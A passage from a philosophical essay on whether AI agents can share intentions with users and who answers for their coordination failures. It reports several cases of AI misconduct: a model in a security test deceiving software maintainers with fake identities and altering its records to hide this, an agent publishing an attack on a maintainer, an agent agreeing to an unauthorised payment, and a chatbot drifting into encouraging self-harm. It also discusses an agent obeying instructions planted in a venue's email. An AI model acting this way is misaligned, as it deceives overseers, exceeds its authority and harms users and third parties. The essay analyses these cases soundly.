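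If Ana used one agent for the venue and another for the hotel, and set them up like Dee's creatures, the venue agent would owe the news about the distant room to the hotel agent, not to Ana. The agents might also be able to release each other, in which case the joint commitment would protect her if one of them quit alone but not if both agreed to quit. An agent can owe her something under a joint commitment only if she is a party to it, as she may be when the approved plan gives her tasks of her own.

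### Partner or contractor

Researchers who build software agents have had to specify how much a delegate may decide for itself. The SharedPlans model began with activities that broke down directly into actions by single agents. Grosz and Kraus recall in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (1996) that the original version was meant to let agents plan together without any of them having to intend to perform another's action. The revised definitions in *Collaborative Plans for Group Activities* (Grosz and Kraus, 1993) cover actions by whole groups and allow an agent to contract out some actions.

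A contractor needn't be a partner in the larger plan. When Ana's agent hires a caterer, the caterer has to deliver lunch for 20 and can do so without knowing where the guests are sleeping. If Ana only ordered a room for 10 and 11 June, the agent is likewise her contractor. When the guild hall cancels, the agent finds another room that fits the order or tells her that it can't, and it has no reason to look up her hotel. If Ana and the agent approved a plan that covers both their tasks, the agent looks more like a partner, whose plans should take account of hers. A principal can turn a partner into a contractor without noticing by pasting only one line of the plan into a new conversation.

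Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who worked on the theory of delegation at Italy's National Research Council, use "delegation" more broadly. In Castelfranchi's *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, the weakest kind of delegation is counting on what someone will do anyway, perhaps without their knowledge. In stronger kinds, one party assigns part of a plan to another, who accepts it. Organisations often hand over resources, powers and some responsibility along with the task.

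Ana may drift from one kind of delegation to another. If the agent has always copied its bookings into her calendar, and she has come to rely on this without asking for it, her delegation is weak. If an update stops the copying, she will miss the change of venue, even though the agent never agreed to tell her about it. The delegation would be stronger if she asked the agent to report every changed booking and it agreed. Giving it a payment card would let it do more but wouldn't oblige it to report changes.

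*The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* separates several dimensions of the discretion that comes with a task: how open the task is, how far the delegate may reopen negotiations on its own initiative, and the degree and kind of control. "Book any suitable room" is an open task, while "book the guild hall" is a closed one. Either could come with permission to go back to Ana and suggest other dates. An agent with a wide choice of rooms but no permission to reopen the plan has no good option when every available room conflicts with something Ana has done.

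The delegate can also restrict or expand the task it was given. In *Levels of delegation and levels of adoption*, Falcone (2000) calls some of the resulting conflicts "collaborative" because they arise from the delegate's wish to help the client better and more deeply.

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi pair levels of delegation with levels of help. Roughly, help is literal when the delegate does just what the client asked, extended when it does that and more, and critical when it changes what the client asked for in order to serve the client's goal. Suppose Ana asked the agent for any room that fits the dates, headcount and budget.

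| Kind of help | What the agent does when the venue cancels | What Ana has to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Books the distant room for 10 and 11 June | Her hotel is 40 minutes away |
| Extended | Books the distant room and moves the guests to a hotel nearby | The agent has done part of her job |
| Critical | Books the nearby room for 12 and 13 June | The dates on her invitations are wrong |

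Literal help produces the misfit between the hotel and the venue, even though it seems a safe way for an agent to respect its principal's authority. Extended help removes the misfit but may cause a collaborative conflict. For example, Ana might have picked her hotel because one speaker uses a wheelchair and the rooms there are step-free, which the agent had no way of knowing. Critical help changes a date that Ana has already announced, so it makes most sense if she has let the agent decide dates.

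The agent could give any of these kinds of help and either tell Ana at once or say nothing. If it has permission to reopen the plan and the distant venue will hold the room for a day, it can also tell her that the room doesn't fit her hotel, describe the other two repairs, and wait for her to choose.

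## Whether an AI agent can be a party to a shared intention

An agent that reports the mismatch between the room and the hotel, then waits for Ana to choose a fix, behaves as a good partner would. But the three theories require more than good behaviour, and so far we have assumed that the agent can meet their requirements. The agent would have to intend the workshop in some sense. Whatever agreed to the plan in April would have to still exist in June to keep to it. The agent would also need beliefs about what Ana believes, and on Gilbert's theory Ana would need to be able to hold it to the agreement.

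### Doing the job of an intention

On Bratman's theory, an intention is a state with a particular function. Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* summarizes that function as settling a question, ruling out conflicting options and prompting the planner to look for means.

This description does not refer to a brain. If the plans of Ana's agent guide its search for rooms and caterers in this way, they do much of what an intention does.

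Other philosophers also define agency by what a thing does. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes Christian List's account, on which an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. List applies this to firms, courts and states, and thinks electronic hardware could realise agency too. Manuel Velasquez objects that only individual people literally have intentions, because only they have the conscious minds that intentions require, and that we talk about a company only *as if* it intended things.

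Some philosophers think the agent would need much more. As Strasser and Wilby explain in *The AI-Stance*, Donald Davidson argued that nobody can have an intention in isolation. Someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee has to believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids can be poured, and so on. Without such beliefs, the intention has no content. Strasser and Wilby assumed that the artificial systems of 2023 were too inflexible to meet this requirement. Language models can now discuss coffee, liquids and pouring at length, so a follower of Davidson has to argue that their sentences don't express beliefs.

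Strasser and Wilby reject the test anyway, because infants and some animals seem to take part in joint actions without a full network of beliefs, and children acquire one gradually. Strasser and Wilby also reject John Searle's view that intentions are biological phenomena like digestion, because the way living things are agents may be only one of several.

The introduction to *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025), an interview with a philosopher at TU Dortmund, takes another condition from Helen Steward, the two-way power to do something or not do it. A person at an open fridge has this power because they can reach for the apple juice or not. A fragile glass has only a one-way power, since it breaks whenever something strikes it. Current AI systems plausibly lack two-way powers. This would matter most for Gilbert's account, because it is hard to see how something that can't refuse a plan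 could express readiness to be committed to it. Bratman's conditions are about how a planner's states work together, and showing that they require an ability to do otherwise would take a further argument.

In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney start from Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that a person acting intentionally knows what they are doing, and why, without having to watch themselves. In their example, a man sketching a robot can say why he is moving the pencil. If an AI tool shades the robot's arm, he can only say that this is how the tool did it. Ana's agent can answer if asked "Why?" about the distant room, and might reply that the room fits the dates and the budget. Zhang and Varshney would call this a simulation of giving reasons, since they think giving reasons is a practice of conscious beings who work out together what counts as a reason.

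They add that even an AI that modelled human minds perfectly would not qualify, so no test of behaviour could count against their view. But we can still test the reasons an agent gives for its choices, whether or not it is conscious. If the agent says it chose the room because of the dates, we can change the dates and see whether it still chooses that room. If it does, the reason it gave doesn't explain its choice.

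A functional account of intention also has to cover whether the agent intends the end, which Bratman requires for shared intention. Strasser and Wilby illustrate why with two people making hollandaise sauce, one of them forced to at gunpoint. The coerced cook may choose every means well and still not be collaborating. In their view, artificial systems can be fully rational about means but can't choose, weigh or reconsider ends, which come from a designer or a user.

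I think this is the wrong test. An employee can intend to open an office in Lisbon even if the idea was entirely her manager's. The intention is hers because of what she then does with it. Bratman requires both parties to intend the end, not to have chosen it. The captive cook differs from her because he is working under threat and without consent, which has nothing to do with where the recipe came from.

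### Keeping hold of the plan

An intention also has to last. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models can become less accurate over long conversations. This is only indirect evidence about whether an agent keeps its goals, because it might forget the headcount while still trying to hold the workshop, or recall every figure after it has switched to planning a seminar.

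Fourie describes a very different kind of failure in an incident from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to trick a maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

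This model kept its goal while repeatedly changing its means. We can't infer from a single test incident how often agents drop ordinary goals, but the incident shows why persistence isn't enough to make an agent a partner. The model bypassed the maintainers' intentions by deceiving them, much as Bratman's mafia walker bypasses his companion's by twisting his arm. An equally persistent agent might save Ana's workshop by forging an email from her.

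To measure the persistence these theories require, a tester would have to distinguish the goal from the plan. Suppose the tester gives an agent Ana's approved plan and a few hundred steps of work. In one version, the agent reads an enthusiastic article about online seminars and should carry on. In another, the venue cancels, and the agent should replace the venue but keep the workshop. In a third, every suitable room in Lisbon is taken, and the agent should give up the workshop and tell Ana. An agent that carried on in all three versions would appear persistent but fail Cohen and Levesque's definition, under which an agent must drop a goal once it believes the goal is impossible.

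The tester would also need to know how the agent kept the goal. Many agents keep a written plan and give it to the model again at each step, so the agent may lose the goal if the plan is removed. The agent's persistence can still be real, just as a forgetful organiser who relies on a diary can still intend to hold a workshop. But this reliance does affect whether we should attribute the intention to the model alone or to the model together with its written plan.

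### Which party made the plan?

When Ana says that "the agent" agreed, she might mean the trained model, the running instance that replied to her, or the whole system, which includes the model, its instructions, its tools and its stored memory.

The model is unlikely to be a party to the shared intention, because it may be booking rooms for thousands of other people at the same time and has no plan for Lisbon until someone gives it one. The instance has the plan in its context, but it may last only as long as the session. If Ana opens a new session with no stored memory, the instance she made the plan with is gone, and the new one has no information about the workshop. The system can last longer, because each new instance can read the stored plan and continue the work.

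In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) discuss the related question of whether the "characters" that language models simulate are continuous minds with beliefs, desires and intentions, or projections in the user's mind. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that they are projections. He points out that the processing is distributed, and that several models may be involved in simulating one character in a single conversation.

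An agent spread across many instances can more easily have one plan than one mind. A bank, for example, still owes you your savings after every clerk you dealt with has retired. According to Fourie, the philosopher Peter French attributed this to a corporation's internal decision structure, its organisation chart and rules, which turn many people's acts into one corporate decision. An agent's memory and instructions could similarly tie a series of instances to one plan. But this comparison won't satisfy Birch if a party to a shared intention has to be a single continuous mind.

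A familiar personality isn't good evidence that the party has survived. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, grants that people seem to talk to some "quasi-persistent identity" when they use ChatGPT or Claude, but describes users who became convinced in 2025 that they had "awakened" a distinct being in the model. Strasser's (2024) lecture slides, *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, include the example of users of the companion app Replika who felt in 2023 that they had lost their best friend because of an update. Ana's case could be the reverse. An update might completely change the agent's tone without changing the plan it uses to choose rooms, and the plan is what she needs to keep.

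Suppose that on Tuesday an instance learns that the guild hall has cancelled, but crashes before saving this to memory. On Wednesday a new instance assures Ana that the hall is booked. If her partner was Tuesday's instance, it had a duty to tell her and then ceased to exist. If her partner is the system, we have to decide whether the system learned about the cancellation and forgot it, or never learned about it. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, if the system forgot, it has lost its goal of informing her, so the two never had a joint commitment to use the hall. If it never learned about the cancellation, it has made no private discovery, and the commitment is intact. Under Gilbert's theory, the system is bound in either case, provided it was ever a party, because forgetting doesn't cancel a joint commitment.

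Two instances can also run at once. If one is negotiating for the distant room while the other tells Ana that the venue will be near her hotel, the system hasn't settled the choice of venue in the way an intention should. A shared memory file helps only if each instance checks it before acting and records what it has done.

### Knowing what Ana knows

Mutual belief requires the agent to have beliefs about Ana's beliefs, and how much sophistication this takes is disputed. In *Pacherie's Objection to Bratman on Shared Intention*, Butterfill presents Elisabeth Pacherie's doubt that all joint action needs as much skill in attributing mental states as Bratman's account seems to demand. Her evidence is that young children appear to act jointly without that much skill.

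Strasser uses a similar idea, Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly's "minimal mindreading", to explain how a participant in a joint action might anticipate what the other will do next. With it, Ana's agent could expect her to book a hotel near the venue without representing what she thinks. But reporting to her also requires the agent to see that it needs to correct her, and for that it has to register that she still thinks the venue is near her hotel when it isn't.

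Roboticists have tried to build the more demanding ability. *Interacting with Machines* (Schmidt and Loidolt, 2023) cites a design in which a robot keeps separate models of how it and its human partner see the world, and plans using its estimate of the partner's knowledge, intentions and skills. Current language-model agents sometimes behave as though they do something similar. Mythos 5 altered its records to look harmless, which suggests that it had some representation of what people would conclude from them, though it may only have reproduced a pattern common in stories about hackers. If it was tracking people's beliefs, it did so to prevent mutual belief. An agent's ability to work out what Ana knows therefore doesn't assure her that it will share information she lacks.

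Mutual belief can also fail because Ana misjudges the agent. Freire and colleagues discuss the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, in which people read more understanding into a program than its workings justify. They cite Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's argument that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but lasts through long exchanges with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that consistency wouldn't show that the impression is right, and that better performance might just make the effect stronger. If the agent writes "Understood, I'll keep your guests close to the venue," Ana may reasonably conclude that it will check each new venue against her hotel. But the agent may only have produced a suitable reply, in which case she thinks they both believe this when only she does.

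Zhang and Varshney think even accurate beliefs on both sides would not be enough for joint action. They follow the philosopher Sebastian Rödl, who holds that joint action requires "consciousness of consciousness". For example, a playwright and an actor putting on a play are each aware of their own part and of the other's understanding of what they are doing together. If a program reads out the actor's lines instead, the playwright is putting on the play alone, however good the performance.

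Yet the account of shared agency that Zhang and Varshney take from Ben Laurence requires each member to understand less. Some suitably placed member has to know what the group is doing, and everyone's actions must make sense as part of it. On a ship in a storm, for example, a sailor hauling a rope can leave the full explanation to the captain, who knows the aim. Ana's agent could fill the sailor's place, since Ana knows what the workshop is for. Zhang and Varshney reply that a sailor *defers* to the captain, while an AI tool merely produces output. This reply depends on their premise about consciousness. Without that premise, an agent that refers questions about the workshop's purpose to Ana does much of what the sailor does.

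### Can something that nobody can blame make a commitment?

If José is walking to the bank with Marta and leaves halfway, she can rebuke him. Strasser and Wilby say it seems senseless to blame or forgive an artificial system, and that we have no idea how to punish one. If Ana can't hold her agent to account, its "I'll book the venue" may not commit it to anything.

The argument doesn't show that commitment requires the possibility of punishment. If José were leaving the country for good that evening, Marta could do nothing to punish him, but he would still owe her the walk. Gilbert's directed obligations require that a demand be appropriate, and it can be appropriate without a penalty behind it. The demand does seem to require a party that can take it *as* a demand and treat it as a reason.

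An agent can act as if it had an obligation to a particular person. When Ana writes "you should have told me", it can explain what happened, correct the booking and report the next change. But it might respond in the same way to anyone. Suppose the distant venue's confirmation email says "You must now book our gala dinner", and the agent books it. The agent has treated the venue's sales pitch like an instruction from its principal, so it does not distinguish the person it has an obligation to from anyone else. An agent that refused the venue but accepted the same instruction from Ana would come closer to having a directed obligation, though someone who thinks obligation requires a conscience would still not be satisfied.

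Being answerable also involves judging who is at fault when joint work goes wrong. Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues, in *Actual or counterfactual?*, asked 10 language models from three companies to assign responsibility to agents in a collaborative task. People base such judgements on the effort that collaborators made or could have made. The models' judgements depended mainly on the force each collaborator used, and they differed from people's when the collaboration failed but not when it succeeded. This suggests that Ana and her agent might disagree about who was at fault when their joint work fails. The models were judging others, so the result doesn't show that they can't answer for their own conduct.

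Fourie separates two kinds of answerability that the discussion so far has treated as one. Moral agency depends on an agent's inner motives, and Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the standard. Legal agency is the power to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. Corporations have it, and we can sue one without deciding whether it has a conscience. Legal status also has two parts, holding rights and having legal agency, and the first doesn't require the second. A young child can hold rights but generally can't make contracts or answer for its actions as an adult can.

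The law could conceivably give an AI system a similar status, and Strasser and Wilby suggest looking into liability insurance for machines. Fourie classes individual legal agency for non-humans as controversial. Even if a legislature created such agency, Ana would gain a claim for compensation, not the standing that Gilbert says comes from making a commitment together. A court can award compensation even when no one has made a joint commitment.

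Salice and Michael (2017), in *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction*, are more optimistic about giving machines commitments. They value commitments because they steady people's motivation to contribute to shared goals and make others more willing to rely on those people. They identify five problems that roboticists could face in implementing commitments and argue for possible solutions. Joint commitments bring further challenges because they involve a group, so the person has to identify with the robot as a fellow member. Ana might never think of herself and her agent as "we", even if the agent met every condition on its side.

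### Junior participants

The requirements are hard to meet in full, and philosophers have drawn three conclusions from this. One is that joint action comes in degrees. In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) consider whether future language models might be "junior participants" in asymmetric joint actions, which fall between using a tool and acting with another person.

Strasser's best argument for the middle category is that we already accept joint actions between unequal parties. An adult and a small child can bake a cake together, although the child understands much less of what they are doing. She calls an interaction quasi-social when people bring their social skills to it and the machine has features that make "social" more than a metaphor. Roughly, she requires minimal agency and minimal coordination, where coordination includes anticipating the other party, exchanging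 social information and having some sense of commitment. In *Carving Up Participation*, Zebrowski and McGraw (2022) also want a graded account that would let artificial systems take part in what they call asymmetrical sociality.

Different participants may supply different parts of this. In the most minimal case Strasser allows, only the human has a sense of commitment. That may accurately describe many people's dealings with their AI agents, but it helps Ana little. Her sense of commitment explains why she keeps her side of the plan, but it gives us no reason to expect the agent to keep its side or to tell her about the room.

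*The AI-Stance*, by Strasser and Wilby, proposes a more definite division, on which we should treat the machine as fully rational about means and as having nothing to contribute about ends. This fits much of Ana's delegation, since she can decide what the workshop is for and let the agent find caterers. It fits badly when the venue cancels and the agent has to choose between keeping the dates and keeping the venue within walking distance. Ana wants both, so choosing means ranking her ends. On this view the agent should hand the question back to her, but first it has to notice that the choice involves ranking ends, and an agent that had nothing to contribute about ends might not notice.

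In *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, Franda and Sansò (2025) object to the comparison with children. Young children and animals lack advanced cognitive abilities, but they have emotions, which play a role in genuinely connecting with others. Artificial systems have no emotions, so Franda and Sansò would call them non-social agents, which act with a purpose but can't enter into social relations. A defender of quasi-sociality can reply that emotions are one way of keeping partners attentive to each other and that a machine might have another. That answers the worry that the agent won't coordinate with Ana, but not the worry that it doesn't care about her.

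### Partners in name

Another response is to stop calling AI agents partners, or to call them that only with a warning. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, argue that collaboration implies parties of similar status, or at least parties that behave as if they were. They suggest that human dignity and transparency may require a sharp line between real and "faux" peers.

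The sailors and their captain show that collaborators can be unequal in authority. Evans and colleagues can accept this, because a sailor and a captain are still the same kind of agent. Strasser's cases, such as the adult and the child, are harder for them. But their point about transparency doesn't depend on whether they can answer those cases. Ana's agent is a commercial product, and calling it her co-worker may lead her to expect a loyalty that nobody built into it. This would be a reason to avoid the word even if the agent met all of Bratman's conditions.

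Schmidt and Loidolt grant machines somewhat more. They sort interactions into four kinds:

| Kind of interaction | Do the parties have a common goal? | What the machine may do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No, each takes the other's activity into account | Its objective may be wholly or partly predefined |
| Collaboration | Yes, set by the human | Humans anticipate and program the full range |
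| Cooperation | Yes, set by the human | Humans don't anticipate the full range |
| Social partnership | Possibly, since it can involve any of the above | Depends on what the parties *are*, and they are generally on a par |

Ana's agent would usually belong under cooperation, since nobody programmed its response to a cancelled venue. Schmidt and Loidolt think such a machine can even help people understand something new. They imagine a solar-powered rover on an unknown planet that keeps taking a winding route through the shade. Months later, scientists discover energy fields in the sunlit areas that would have drained it. The rover helped produce the discovery, but in their view it did so blindly, and only the scientists could make sense of it.

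Social partnership requires more because partners, unlike hammers, can betray each other. Schmidt and Loidolt explain the difference using Immanuel Kant's distinction between a mere means and an end in itself. We expect a partner to respect us, at least some of the time, as more than a means to their own goals, and a partner has to be something we could respect in the same way. Schmidt and Loidolt don't require full Kantian autonomy, which would exclude children and working animals. But they insist that being a partner depends on what the other party is, and that a user's experience of it as a partner isn't enough. They advise against calling a machine a social partner until someone explains how it could be an end in itself.

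They also note that robotics researchers nearly always use accounts of joint action like Bratman's, and suspect they do so because such accounts can be modelled as information processing. They think it would be hard to make sense of Gilbert's joint commitment between parties without subjective experience, since a machine's commitment would lack the inner affirmation of a human one.

That last step is open to question on Gilbert's own terms. In her account, Ned can remain committed to the hike after privately deciding to turn back, so a feeling of affirmation isn't what keeps the commitment in place. Schmidt and Loidolt could reply that he needed such a feeling to *enter* the commitment. But Gilbert requires only that he openly express his readiness, and they would need a further argument to show that an entity without consciousness can't be ready.

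### Acting together without planning

Asarnow offers a third way out, which is to keep shared agency and drop the requirement of shared intention. He writes about small children and some animals. They pursue goals over short periods but lack intentions in Bratman's sense, because they don't make the layered plans that such intentions belong to. Asarnow starts with imaginary agents that have only beliefs and desires, then adds one psychological resource at a time and asks at each stage what kinds of social life the agents could have. He doesn't discuss AI, so applying his account to Ana's agent is an inference.

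Asarnow argues for what he calls a parity thesis, that if agents who satisfy Bratman's conditions count as acting together, then so do certain agents who don't plan. Their shared agency differs only in that it doesn't extend over time. The capacities they need include a "taste for sociality", a grasp of what others think and want, and acceptance of certain norms of rationality. Asarnow doubts that "shared agency" names one thing with clear boundaries, so he sees no need to choose a single list of conditions.

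This seems promising for an AI agent whose intentions are in doubt, because Ana and the agent might act together for the ten minutes they spend comparing rooms even if the agent has no lasting plan. But a workshop takes weeks to arrange, and Asarnow's agents have no long-range plans to keep consistent over that time. The trouble over the hotel arises because Ana relies on Monday's booking when she makes her own on Thursday.

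His proposal also removes the planning requirement, which is the one AI agents come closest to meeting. Ana's agent is fairly good at drafting a plan with steps and sub-steps, but it is much less clear whether the agent likes doing things with other people, or has desires of any kind. A toddler handing blocks to her father likes doing things with him but is poor at planning. A theory designed to include the toddler may therefore exclude the agent.

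### What each theory can't do without

The theories put their weight on different requirements, so the agent's chances depend on which one we apply.

| | Bratman | Cohen and Levesque | Gilbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The agent intends the workshop, partly by way of Ana's intention | The agent has the workshop as a goal and keeps it until an agreed kind of reason ends it | The agent expresses readiness to be committed, and may later want something else |
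| Identity | One planner, for as long as the intention lasts | One party, until both believe that the goal has ended | One party, until the commitment is fulfilled or the parties cancel it |
| Mutual belief | The intentions are out in the open | Needed at every level, both to begin and to end | Common knowledge that both have expressed readiness |
| Answerability | Not required | Not required, though the agent has to keep trying to inform Ana | Required, because each party owes the other its part |

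Bratman's theory is the easiest for an AI agent to satisfy. A system with a lasting memory could have states that function as intentions without being conscious or answerable to anyone. It would still have to pursue the shared goal through Ana's intention without bypassing it, and be disposed to make its plans mesh with hers, for example by checking her hotel before booking a room. Failing one of Bratman's conditions wouldn't by itself rule the agent out, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

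Cohen and Levesque's definition also doesn't require consciousness or blame. It uses only beliefs and goals, which is one reason Tambe could build a version of it into software. But it is hard to satisfy because it sets exact requirements for those beliefs and goals. The agent has to keep the goal of informing Ana through every crash, update and new session. If it loses one discovery between Tuesday and Wednesday, it may never have had a joint commitment.

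Gilbert's theory requires the least of the agent's private goals. The agent could prefer a seminar, or have no preference, and still be bound. But the theory also has the strictest requirement for standing, because the agent must be the kind of thing that can owe Ana a room and that she can rightly rebuke for booking the wrong one.

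## Who answers for coordination and reporting if the AI agent cannot

Suppose the sceptics are right and Ana's agent can't owe anybody anything. Ana still booked a hotel because the agent told her where the venue would be, and nobody told her when the venue moved. If she has a complaint, it must be against a person or a company. The obvious candidates are the developer, which built the agent, and the deployer, which offers it to her as a service. (One company may be both.)

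### Assurance and reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Bratman traces obligations between partners to Thomas Scanlon's principle of fidelity, or Principle F, which covers expectations that people intentionally create in others.

Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, distinguishes Principle F from Scanlon's weaker principles about misleading people. If you have led someone to expect something, you can satisfy the weaker principles by warning them or compensating them for their losses. Principle F requires you to do what they expect, even if they haven't acted on the expectation. In Scanlon's example, a man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently without the promise, but you still owe him your silence because you gave him an assurance.

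If a human assistant assured Ana that the venue would be near her hotel, Principle F would require him to find a venue nearby, even if she hadn't booked the hotel yet. The weaker principles would let him warn her in time instead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes two problems for theories that derive obligation from expectation. The first is that they are circular, since Ana trusts the assistant because he is obliged to keep his word, but on these theories he is obliged only because she trusts him. This is less of a problem with an AI agent, which she can trust for its track record without thinking it is obliged to do anything. The second problem is harder to avoid. Scanlon discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. If obligation requires expectation, he seems to owe nothing. By the same reasoning,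 a company would owe its customers less as its agents became less reliable.

*A Dual Aspect Theory of Shared Intention* (Alonso, 2016) starts from reliance, which is compatible with a good deal of doubt. On this theory, people who share an intention each intend the activity and rely on the other to do the same, and all this is common knowledge. You can rely on an indecisive friend to come dancing, and buy two tickets, without enough evidence to believe that she'll come, as long as you don't have enough evidence to believe that she won't. So Ana can doubt her agent and still rely on it when she books a hotel.

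Each partner strengthens the other's reliance by openly keeping to the plan. People can lose time, money and other opportunities by relying on someone, so Alonso argues that partners normally owe each other protection from these losses. A partner who won't do their part has to give timely warning, and one who neither warns nor performs has to compensate the other. These are moral obligations, and special circumstances can prevent them from arising, so two people who share an intention to rob a bank don't owe it to each other to carry out the robbery.

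Suppose Ana can change her hotel free of charge until 1 June, and after that a change costs €300. If the venue cancels on 28 May and she hears the same day, she can move without loss. If she doesn't hear until 3 June, she needs either a new venue near her hotel or €300 to cover the change. An AI agent can warn her and book the new venue, but it has no money of its own, so a person or a company has to pay any compensation.

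Alonso's argument supports a duty to report more strongly than it supports a duty to mesh. A partner who warns Ana in time has protected her from the loss, even if the hotel and the venue are still 40 minutes apart.

The company has no part in Ana's plan and may not know about it, so it doesn't owe her anything as a partner. But Alonso adapts his argument from Scanlon's principle about inducing reliance, which doesn't require a shared intention. A bus company doesn't know who is waiting at a stop, but it published the timetable so that people would wait there. Similarly, a company that advertises an agent people can leave their bookings to has encouraged Ana to rely on that agent.

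### When the law protects reliance

Common law courts are more cautious about imposing liability when the only loss is financial. *The Ambit of Negligence Liability for Pure Economic Loss* (Gergen, 2006) adopts a test from the legal scholar Stephen Perry. Someone who provides a service or information generally owes you care if they reasonably appear to be inviting you to rely on them. Perry's example is Immanuel Kant, who took such regular walks that a citizen could set his watch by them. Even if Kant knew the citizen did this, he could stay at home without breaching any duty, unless he had told the citizen to rely on him.

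The law imposes a duty more readily when people might be hurt. In Gergen's variation, a father stands at a street corner every morning to see his own child across. He knows that other parents now let their children walk to school alone because he is there. He has to tell them before he stops, although he never invited them to rely on him.

Ana has lost only money, so she needs to have been invited to rely on the agent. If the agent has always copied its bookings into her calendar, but neither it nor the company ever said it would, she is in the same position as the citizen with the watch. If the company's website says that the agent reports every changed booking, the company has invited her to rely on it.

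The small print may complicate this. "Check all bookings yourself" weakens the invitation to rely on the agent. "We accept no responsibility for losses" weakens it less under Perry's test, which doesn't require the company to have meant to pay for its mistakes, though the sentence may still matter as a term of Ana's contract. Gergen accepts that courts can refuse to find a duty where another body of law traditionally governs the matter, or where the customer had other ways to protect herself. A court might therefore refer Ana to the contract she accepted when she signed up.

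### The law of principal and agent

In American law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of that law, requires an agent to stay within the authority the principal has given. The agent must also make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the principal would want or that matter to the agent's work.

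A human assistant who booked the distant room might say that he had stayed within his authority, because the room fit the dates and the budget. He would find it harder to excuse not telling Ana, since he had good reason to think she would want to know. The duty to tell her applies even when the goal is still achievable, so it covers cases that Cohen and Levesque's definition doesn't. It also doesn't depend on a shared intention.

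In return, the principal must deal fairly and in good faith with the agent, which includes telling the agent about risks in the work that she knows of and the agent doesn't.

None of this applies directly to Ana's AI agent. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. The venue can therefore treat the agent's booking as Ana's own. But this doesn't help Ana, because an instrument can't owe her information, and the company that supplied it doesn't become her agent by doing so.

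In *Governing AI Agents*, legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong. For example, an AI agent may have information its user lacks, or too much discretion. But he doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on systems that act very quickly and make decisions that are hard to interpret.

Some legislatures have started to address cases where no one answers for what an AI system does. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a California law, AB 316, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves simply by saying that it acted autonomously. The law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

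### Yao's interaction types

Yao proposes dividing responsibility by finding where the plan between user and agent broke down, using the paper's own version of Bratman's conditions.

Yao doesn't think AI agents meet these conditions. The agents create a "functional illusion" of doing so because they adjust to feedback, break goals into steps and keep track of a long conversation. Users then check less and trust more, as they might with a competent colleague. When the illusion breaks down and someone is harmed, the condition that failed suggests which legal doctrine to apply.

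The paper distinguishes three types of interaction and divides collaborative planning in two:

| Type of interaction | Who plans | Legal comparison | Who is likely to be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person decides each step | A defective product or a missing warning | The developer, if the tool is defective |
| Collaborative planning, with the AI following the person | The person sets the goal and the AI chooses the means | An independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
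| Collaborative planning, with the person following the AI | The AI recommends and the person carries it out | A professional relying on a consultant | The developer if the interface hid its uncertainty, or the professional who ignored clear warnings |
| Autonomous drift | The AI pursues something the person never endorsed | An employee on a "frolic", away from the job | The developer |

Yao's main example of drift is a companion chatbot that comes to encourage self-harm even though no user asked it to. Yao draws the scenario from lawsuits against Character Technologies.

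A single task can include several types, so courts would classify the step that did the harm. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to activity on GitHub and blog about its work. On Yao's analysis, this began as collaboration and shifted towards drift when the agent wrote the attack. The system also let the agent take the legally risky step of publishing the attack without the operator's review or confirmation, which was a further problem.

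### The Davos sponsorship

The clearest test of Yao's framework is a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

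Yao proposes that a court answer four questions using the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals.

| Question | Answer in the Davos case |
|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes, to get a speaking slot or meetings |
| Do the agent's declared sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? | Yes, if the log shows that the agent chose sponsorship as a way in |
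| Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions? | The request didn't cover it, though the log might show a wider grant of authority |
| Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | Yes, it agreed to a large payment while he was asleep |

On these answers, the agent pursued an authorised goal by unauthorised means, so this was collaboration and not drift. Yao compares Heyneman to a client who tells an independent contractor what to achieve but not how. Such a client generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. The developer, deployer or tool provider may be liable if the system had no spending cap and didn't ask for confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to make payments.

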